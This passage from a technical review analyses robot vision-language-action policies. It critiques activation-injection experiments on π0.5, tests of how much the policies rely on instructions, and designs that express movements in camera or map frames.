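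Even for π0.5, "following task A" means only resembling it more than task B. In a smaller set of 35 episodes with full injection, the average cosine with task A's movements was 0.55, well short of a copy. The cosine measure is also lenient. In a test with 54 episodes, shuffling the recorded steps into a random order only reduced the rate of following task A from 100% to 87%. A gripper moving through shuffled steps does not follow task A's path, but its movements may still point in similar directions on average. By a stricter measure, which compares the shapes of whole paths and allows for differences in speed, 87% of 338 episodes were closer to task A.

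### The same injection on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial arm, after training the model on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without any edit, the model succeeded in 76.2% of attempts. They recorded its activations while it put a soft toy in a bowl and while it stacked a grey block on a blue one, then injected each recording during the other task.

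With the block-stacking activations, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials, even though the instruction was about the toy. With the toy activations, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In every trial the arm first reached for the injected target, and the other eight went off course only after the gripper failed to grasp the toy. Without injection, the arm never did the uninstructed task in 49 trials. With random vectors, it did so once in 48 trials.

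The researchers then moved the object from the recorded task 10–15 cm. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the recorded place and closed its gripper on empty air. When two blocks were swapped, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong colour order. Moving an object about 1 cm was enough to make the grasp fail.

When the policy received the instruction for the same task with nothing injected, the arm went to the object's new position. This is the most informative trial in the series, but the paper gives no count for it.

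### Why replay does not reveal the policy's frame

Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the expert's 18 layers. To produce a movement, the expert refines random noise ε in ten steps. At each step, the output of the final layer determines a correction v_k, so the finished movement is

a = ε + (1/10) Σ v_k

Overwriting the final layer at every action token replaces each correction with the one from task A. Task B's images and instruction no longer have any way to affect the movement. The recorded corrections add up to 10(a_A − ε_A), so the result is

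a_injected = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

Grant and colleagues give this formula in an appendix and confirm it. When they reused the noise from task A, injection reproduced task A's movement exactly. They reused the noise on the real arm but used new noise in the simulations, which helps explain why the simulated movements only loosely resembled the originals.

The override rate would be just as high for a policy that tracked objects perfectly. Suppose such a policy locates a cup and converts its position into a movement in its last layers. Copying the activations from those layers into a new scene would send the arm to the cup's old position, because the activations already contain the movement. On the real arm, the 50 trials with displaced objects amount to replaying a recorded movement. They show that nothing after the injected layers corrects the movement, but they don't show that the policy stores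 an object's position as a fixed coordinate.

Two other results that seem to support the idea of a stored program have the same explanation. Cutting the fine-tuning data to a tenth left the rate at 54 of 54 episodes, which would happen with any competent policy whose output has been replaced. Random vectors failed to impose task A because they contain no recorded movement.

Grant and colleagues left the policy some influence by replacing only a fraction α of the activation in both layers with activation from task A. The arm followed task A in 4 of 35 episodes at α = 0.25 and in 34 of 35 at α = 0.5. These results are also compatible with a simple mixture of two movements. If layer 17 mostly passes its input along, blending in both layers leaves only (1 − α)² of the live activation, so at α = 0.5 about three quarters of the final activation would come from task A.

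About four fifths of the π0.5 episodes (1,614 of 1,968) seem to come from LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks in one shared scene. If task A was about the wine bottle and task B about the bowl, the bottle was still in its usual place during task B, so an arm moving towards the bottle was also moving towards its recorded coordinates. Distinguishing the two requires scenes in which the object has moved.

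"Absolute workspace coordinates" may also be the wrong description of what the arm replays. Grant and colleagues describe π0.5's actions as small shifts and rotations of the gripper. Shifts aren't measured from a fixed origin, so replaying them leads to the recorded place only if the arm starts from the recorded position. If the arm starts 5 cm further left, the replayed shifts should end 5 cm too far left, whereas a program tied to the workspace would correct for the difference.

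The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the coordinates are fixed in the workspace or relative to the scene, and they suggest shifting or rotating the whole simulated world to find out. This would not help when the last layers are replaced, because the recorded movement does not depend on the scene.

For OpenVLA-OFT, the researchers injected activations at several depths, from the first layer to the last, and the rate was still 96.4%. But this model processes images, words and actions in a single network, so replacing one layer's output for all tokens makes the later layers repeat the computation from task A, however early the edit comes. When the two runs had sequences of different lengths, the edit covered only the action tokens, but the reported rate combines both kinds of edit.

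### Finding the stage at which the position becomes fixed

Without injection, the real arm reached for the displaced object, so something before the last two layers must have used the object's current position. Li's policies also ran without injection but reached for the object's old position. Training may explain the difference, since LIBERO-Object never required a policy to look for its target. The size of the displacement may matter too, because a shift of 10–15 cm on the real table could still be within the range of positions in the demonstrations. Displacement also hurts π0.5 in simulation, where Grant and colleagues report that its success on LIBERO falls from 92–98% to 8–38% when the LIBERO-PRO benchmark moves the objects.

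The paper also describes how, when the recording ended and the policy regained control, the real arm performed fragments of its trained tasks where they had occurred in training. This could be spatial overfitting in an unedited policy, but the interrupted task had left the robot in an unusual situation, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

Grant and colleagues displaced objects only while replacing activations in the last two layers. Copying activations from earlier layers would help to find where the policy fixes the target's position. Suppose the cup was on the left in the recorded run and is now on the right. Activations from the last layers will send the arm left. Those from an early layer might send it right, if they specify only that the target is the cup and later layers compute its position. The layer at which the arm's direction switches from right to left would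 show where the position becomes fixed.

Their experiments on the VLM come closer to this test. They replaced the instruction with filler, a string of function words of the same length. π0.5 then completed the intended LIBERO-Goal task in 12 of 150 attempts, compared with 139 with the real instruction. Next, they took the difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with the filler, and added it as a single direction to the instruction's tokens at layer 2 of the VLM. Success rose to 113 of 150. Adding a random direction instead gave 6 successes, and adding the direction for another task gave 2.

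Similar edits restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, though some needed a different vector for each token. The edits had almost no effect in OpenVLA-OFT. In four of the five policies, therefore, the robot's behaviour depends on task-selecting information in the part that processes language.

The objects stayed in place in these experiments, so the direction could represent either "the wine bottle" or "the place where the bottle stands". Li did swap the objects, and π0 went to the old location. However, Li copied activations from every layer, and the instruction's tokens can take in information from the image as they pass through the VLM. By the later layers, the recorded activations for "bottle" may already have included the bottle's old location, much as object words carry spatial IDs in ordinary VLMs. A cleaner test would be to swap the objects and then add only the layer-2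 direction. If the arm went to the bottle's new location, that would show that the direction identifies an object and that later layers locate it in the current image.

### Goals in the VLM and coordinates in the expert

Grant and colleagues propose that the VLM selects the goal and the action expert holds the coordinates. The edits to the instruction's tokens are good evidence for the first claim. For the second, the researchers cite separate injections into each part of SmolVLA. Injecting into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting into the VLM mostly left the robot stalled until time ran out.

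Probes gave similar results. In SmolVLA, probes of the expert recovered 58% as much information about the state of the robot and its surroundings as a reference probe could, while probes of the VLM recovered 13%. In π0.5, probes identified the goal with up to 76.4% accuracy in the VLM and 66.4% in the expert. The gap in π0.5 is small, and both parts evidently contain some information about the goal.

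Replacing the action expert's final layers misdirects the arm, as expected, but this does not show that object positions first appear in those layers. Kim and colleagues used probes to read object positions from the image tokens in π0.5's VLM, before the action expert produces a movement. The expert may turn those positions into movements without keeping a separate map.

These experiments also do not show which frame the arm follows, because the researchers did not move the cameras or the robot's base independently of the scene. An arm that reaches for an object's old location may be following the object's old position in the camera image. Mirroring the images could help test this, because a reach to the mirrored position would be evidence that the policy relied on the image. Grant and colleagues found that flipping the camera images reduced the success rate of every policy they tested to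 zero, but they do not report where the arms went.

### When the scene outweighs the instruction

Instructions matter more in some tasks than in others. The table compares the success rates (in percent) that Grant and colleagues measured with the correct instruction and with an empty one. In LIBERO-Object, the arrangement of items differs between tasks and can reveal which task to do, whereas all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene.

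| Policy | LIBERO-Object, correct instruction | LIBERO-Object, empty | LIBERO-Goal, correct instruction | LIBERO-Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 | 0.0 | – | – |

The low scores on LIBERO-Goal are reasonable, since a policy that picked one of the ten tasks at random would be right 10% of the time. They also show that these policies normally use the instruction there. SmolVLA scored zero on LIBERO-Object for a different reason. It failed with every meaningless prompt the researchers tried, so it seems to need a recognisable instruction before it will act.

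Wrong instructions are a better test than empty ones of whether a model follows language. When the instruction named a different object, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60–90% of attempts on LIBERO-Object but in only 4–10% on LIBERO-Goal. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

The policies' late layers still represent the prompt's wording even when the robot acts as if the wording had not changed. Linear probes on these layers identified the type of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. This is an easy distinction, because any trace of the different wording would be enough to make it.

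Grant and colleagues conclude that policies rely on language only when the scene leaves the task open. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that whether a scene does so depends on the training data. Their scenes contained several possible targets, so the image alone did not show which one the robot should reach for. But each layout had been paired with only one target in training, and the policy mostly ignored new instructions. In LIBERO-Goal, the same scene had been paired with ten different instructions, so a policy could learn the tasks only by using the words.

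In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied which words affect the action expert. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object that was not in the scene, or deleting the whole instruction. They then patched activations in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 between runs with the original and altered instructions, and measured how this changed the error in predicting the demonstrated movement.

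Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but little to synonyms or absent objects. The effects were largest in the early layers of GR00T, and were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones in π0.5. To save computation, Wulff and Cangelosi estimated most effects from gradients and checked some by patching. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09), so only the results from patched layers are good evidence about π0.5.

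The study did not run the robots, and the paper is inconsistent about whether a positive score means the original words made the prediction better or worse. The results therefore show that direction words influence the planned movement, but not that the arm would go to the correct side. The contrast with absent objects still fits the other findings. When "the left plate" is changed to "the right plate", the new phrase refers to another plate in view, whereas the name of an absent object gives the policy no new target.

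## Models built around an explicit frame

Most robot policies have to learn how the camera frame relates to the base frame, and the DROID dataset alone contains 1,417 camera viewpoints. Some designers now supply this relation by expressing movements in the camera frame, drawing the axes of movement on the image, or building a map with fixed coordinates into the model.

### Movements in the camera frame

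*Grounding Actions in Camera Space* introduces observation-centric VLA, in which the policy outputs movements in the camera frame. Before training, software converts every recorded movement into that frame using the camera's measured pose. When the robot runs, the software converts the policy's output back.

Let P₁ and P₂ be the gripper's poses before and after a movement, each a 4 × 4 matrix that combines an orientation and a position in the base frame. Let T be the matrix that converts base coordinates to camera coordinates. The movement in each frame is

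A_base = P₂P₁⁻¹

A_cam = (TP₂)(TP₁)⁻¹ = T A_base T⁻¹

If the gripper moves without rotating, this reduces to Δp_cam = RᵀΔp_base, where R is the camera-to-base rotation from the cup example and Rᵀ reverses it. If the gripper has to move 10 cm forward, 5 cm to the robot's left and 4 cm down to reach the cup, its displacement in the base frame is (0.10, 0.05, −0.04) m. The camera faces the robot, so in the camera frame the displacement is (0.05, 0.04, −0.10) m, or 5 cm right, 4 cm down and 10 cm towards the camera.

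If the camera turns 5° to its right, the base-frame displacement stays the same, while the camera-frame displacement becomes (0.059, 0.040, −0.095). A base-frame policy therefore has to output the same displacement for two different images, whereas a camera-frame policy can work out its output from the gripper and the cup in the image, without knowing where the camera is. The camera-frame policy still has to estimate depth, and someone has to measure the camera's new pose. With the old measurement, the software would send the gripper about 1 cm off course over this 12 cm movement.

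The formula has a drawback when the gripper rotates. Suppose the gripper is 1 m in front of the camera and turns 10° in place about a vertical axis. A_cam describes this turn as a rotation about the camera followed by a corrective shift of 17 cm. The Qwen Team points out in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) that this makes A_cam more sensitive to calibration errors. The team's own VLA, trained on about 38,100 hours of demonstrations, also outputs camera-frame movements, but it separates the gripper's displacement from its rotation, so the shift in this example would be zero.

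Observation-centric VLA compares the two frames by training the same small policy with each kind of output. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | Base frame | Camera frame |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, varied cameras, continuous movements | 45.2 | 53.2 |
| Simulation, varied cameras, movements in bins | 38.6 | 52.4 |
| Real arm, 15 tasks, same camera as in training | 58.0 | 68.0 |
| Real arm, 15 tasks, new camera nearby | 41.3 | 54.0 |
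| Real arm, 8 tasks, slightly varied camera positions | 61.3 | 73.8 |

In simulation, 20 cameras filmed each demonstration from viewpoints drawn from a set of 300,000 random ones. The policies for the real arm first trained on DROID and then learned each task from ten demonstrations.

The camera-frame policy was better in every test, but its lead on the real arm was almost as large with the original camera (10 points) as with a new one (12.7). With only 150 attempts per result, the difference between those two leads could easily be chance. A fixed camera requires one constant conversion, which a network should be able to memorise, so the lead with the original camera needs another explanation. That lead may come from the earlier training on DROID, where the camera-frame policy could learn one relation between images and movements for all viewpoints.

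The camera-frame system also has more information in this comparison. Its software uses the new camera's measured pose, whereas the base-frame policy receives only a picture and an instruction. Testing a base-frame policy that also receives the pose would show how much of the gain comes from this information and how much from the choice of frame.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, found a much larger gap between two versions of an inverse-dynamics model, which receives two images and estimates the movement that leads from the first to the second. One version described the movement by the gripper's start and end points in the image, the change in depth, the rotation and the gripper's opening. The other output three-dimensional poses in the environment's coordinates.

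Zhao and colleagues applied both versions to recorded videos of unfamiliar tasks and had a simulated robot carry out the recovered movements. The camera-based version succeeded in 29.2% of attempts and the pose version in none. They conclude that the pose version had memorised the coordinate conventions of its training environments. But a score of zero is not surprising, because images do not show where a new environment has its origin or which way its axes point. After adaptation with ten examples, the camera-based version succeeded in 37.8% of attempts and the pose version in 2.3%. These results are more informative, because a few known positions are enough to determine the rotation and shift between coordinate systems, yet the pose version did not learn them from this training.

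Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their model, which uses camera-based movements, cannot handle tasks in which the gripper leaves the picture for long or something blocks the camera. They also used inverse-dynamics models to help train other models within a single environment. On the harder tasks of the RoboTwin benchmark, a version that output poses helped more than one that output camera-based movements, which they attribute to the camera being blocked.

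### Transfer to other robots

A camera-frame movement does not refer to a particular arm, so it might also help a policy control an unfamiliar robot. The Qwen Team fine-tuned two versions of its model in simulation on one two-armed robot. One version output joint angles, and the other output camera-frame movements of the gripper. The team then tested both versions on three other robots without further training, keeping the cameras in the same positions. The table gives success rates in percent.

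| Robot | Joint angles | Camera-frame movements |
|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 37.6 | 42.9 |
| UR5 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Franka Panda | 1.8 | 5.9 |

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the camera frame. The same joint angles put differently built arms in different poses, so describing the gripper's movement in any frame might transfer better between arms than joint angles do. On the robot used in training, the two versions did about equally well. In the hardest condition, the joint-angle version scored 62.6% and the camera-frame version scored 60.8%.

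In *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, the Qwen Team trained a model on about 6,000 demonstrations from another robot and 130 from an ARX robot, then tested it on a real ARX in four tasks that the ARX demonstrations did not cover. The full model succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 of 40 for a version without the unified description of gripper movements. The frame may not account for all of the improvement, because the unified scheme also encodes the camera's pose in the action expert's attention.

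### Axes drawn into the picture

Another approach is to show the model the frame it must answer in. In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw three axes on the image from a camera on the robot's wrist. The axes start at the tool's working point, between the gripper's fingers, and show the directions in which the model can move the gripper. The prompt explains the axes and units, and the VLM writes its movement as text. One example specifies 6 cm in the direction (0.40, −0.10, 0.91), which is 2.4 cm along the first axis, 0.6 cm backwards along the second and 5.5 cm along the third. Software then rotates this movement into the robot's base frame and calculates the joint angles.

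To draw an axis, the software projects two points into the image, the tool's position p and a point a distance ℓ along the axis:

u₀ = π(p), u_i = π(p + ℓRe_i)

Here π is the pinhole projection, R is the orientation of the movement axes in the camera frame, and e_i is the axis to draw. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 500 pixels, and the tool is 20 cm ahead of it and 4 cm below its line of sight. The origin then appears 100 pixels below the image centre. If the first axis points to the camera's right and is 5 cm long, it ends 125 pixels to the right of the origin.

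The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the tool and its axes stay in nearly the same place in the picture. The model therefore never has to estimate a changing camera pose. The picture does not show distance directly, so a depth camera measures how far away the nearest surface is along the tool's direction of approach.

Without any training on robot movements, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 79.4% of attempts at six tasks, such as picking up a block and closing a drawer. When Yi and colleagues removed either the drawn frame or the depth information, success fell to zero on every task. The model also needed written reasoning, without which success fell to 11.7%. This last result fits the earlier finding that VLMs handle changes of viewpoint better in several steps than in one.

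The fall to zero shows that the model needs the drawn axes, but not that it reads directions from them correctly. Without the axes, it has to write numbers for a coordinate system it cannot see. To test whether it reads directions correctly, an experimenter would have to rotate the drawn axes by 90°, leave the software unchanged, and check whether the arm moves at right angles to its previous path. Measuring only success would not be enough, because a model that followed the rotated axes faithfully would also fail.

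Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on a UR3 arm and transferred it to a Flexiv arm with a different number of joints. Average success on six harder tasks fell slightly, from 63.9% to 62.2%. They did not test a version without the axes, so the result does not show that the axes made the transfer possible.

### A map inside a video model

Camera-frame movements and drawn axes help with what is in view. Questions about a whole room, or flights across a city, also require a record of what has left the picture. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpaceMind++*, build such a record into a VLM that answers questions about videos. A separate network estimates a three-dimensional position for every part of every frame in one coordinate system. The model then sorts the image features into a grid of small cubes, called voxels:

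voxel index = ⌊(p − c) / r⌋ + 50

where p is a feature's position, c is the average of the reliably estimated positions, r is the width of a voxel, and the brackets mean rounding down. The grid has 100 voxels along each axis, so adding 50 puts c in the middle. If a chair lies at (0.23, −0.11, 0.40) relative to c and r is 0.05, its index is (54, 47, 58). When the camera sees the chair again from another side, the chair should land in the same voxel.

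The model averages the features in each voxel, leaving out those that differ too much from the rest, and records when the voxel first came into view. Attention then exchanges information between voxels and passes the result back to the image tokens, using rotary encodings of three-dimensional position. The language model receives these enriched image tokens rather than the map.

This map is world-centred, but it has no fixed unit of length because the network that estimates positions gives only relative distances. To answer a question in metres, the model has to get the scale from another source, such as the usual sizes of objects.

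Adding the map raised the score on VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, from 66.3 to 68.9. The final model scored 73.2, but it also had more training data and additional coordinate codes. Gu and colleagues caution that their comparisons are not strictly controlled. Even the first gain could come from pooling features across frames or from additional computation. A version with the same voxels but shuffled coordinates would help test this, because it would keep the pooling and computation but have no usable layout.

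### A map for a drone

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Memory, Egocentric Acting*, combine a map with movement. Their drone has to find a place in a city from a written description. It fills in a map with north at the top as it flies, and the network predicts the destination in the map's coordinates. Software converts the remaining distance into movements relative to the drone:

(forward, left) = R(−ψ)(Δx, Δy)

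where ψ is the drone's heading, measured anticlockwise from east. If the destination is 30 m east and 40 m north and the drone faces north, it has to fly 40 m forward and 30 m to its right. In the experiments, the heading stayed the same throughout each flight, so the software only had to account for the drone's changing position.

Adding map features to a version that had only visual features from the accumulated aerial picture gave the largest improvement, raising the share of flights that ended within 20 m of the destination from 0.82% to 12.27%. The map features also included terrain height, the area already explored and the outlines of landmarks, with those named in the instruction marked separately, so this comparison does not isolate the value of a world-centred frame. Much of the gain may come from knowing where the named landmarks are.

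In a cleaner comparison, Xu and colleagues kept all these features and changed only the coordinates attached to each map cell. They tried no coordinates, coordinates relative to the drone, and coordinates relative to the map's centre. The table gives success rates in percent on two versions of the CityNav benchmark. In the last column, the drone stopped updating its destination after 24 predictions and flew to the median of those predictions.

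| Coordinates of map cells | CityNav | Refined CityNav | Refined CityNav, fixed destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.55 | 14.31 | 14.39 |
| Relative to the drone | 8.46 | 11.35 | 14.46 |
| Relative to the map's centre | 9.27 | 15.76 | 16.54 |

Map-centred coordinates had no clear advantage over using none. They did slightly worse on CityNav, and their 1.5-point lead in the middle column is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs for this policy, which was 1.9 points. However, flights ended closer to the destination on average with map-centred coordinates.

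Drone-centred coordinates did worse than map-centred ones, most clearly on the refined benchmark without a fixed destination. The network always had to output the destination in map coordinates, so with drone-centred inputs it also had to learn to convert between the two frames. The result may therefore come from using the same frame for input and output, as when a robot arm's movements are expressed in the camera frame, rather than from a general advantage of world-centred frames.

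Xu and colleagues also altered a trained policy's map without changing the policy's weights. When they hid the parts of the aerial picture that were no longer in view, success over 500 flights fell from 24.2% to 18.8%. This drop indicates that the policy uses what it saw earlier. But hiding a region removes both its appearance and its location, so the test does not show how the policy uses the map's coordinates.

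### From better scores to missing frames

The gains suggest that ordinary training often fails to align pictures with movements. The simulated comparison in *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* is the best evidence, because the base-frame policy learned from tens of thousands of trajectories with varied cameras and still did 8–14 points worse. However, the policy was a small model with a single external view. If that view does not show enough of the robot, it may not contain the information needed to convert between the camera and base frames, and more training would not help. The gap may therefore reflect missing information as well as a failure to learn the conversion.

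Better scores also don't show that a network has formed a shared frame. When movements are expressed in the camera's frame, the network never has to convert a position into the base frame, because software does that afterward. The robot can therefore cope with a new camera even if every internal representation in the network changes when the camera turns. The method also doesn't settle what words mean, since "left" in an instruction may still mean the robot's left rather than the camera's. The Qwen Team's prompts partly address this by stating whether the camera is on the arm's side or the opposite side.

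An experimenter could test whether a network uses the frame it receives by supplying a false one and checking whether the predicted error appears. Changing the calibration in observation-centric VLA would not show this, because the arm would move incorrectly whatever the network had computed. In the Qwen Team's model, the camera's pose also enters the action expert, so the experimenter could falsify it there and leave the final conversion correct. In the video model, moving a sofa's voxels should change the answer about its distance from a table. In the drone's map, moving the named landmark 50 m east should move the predicted destination by about the same amount. None of these papers reports such a test.
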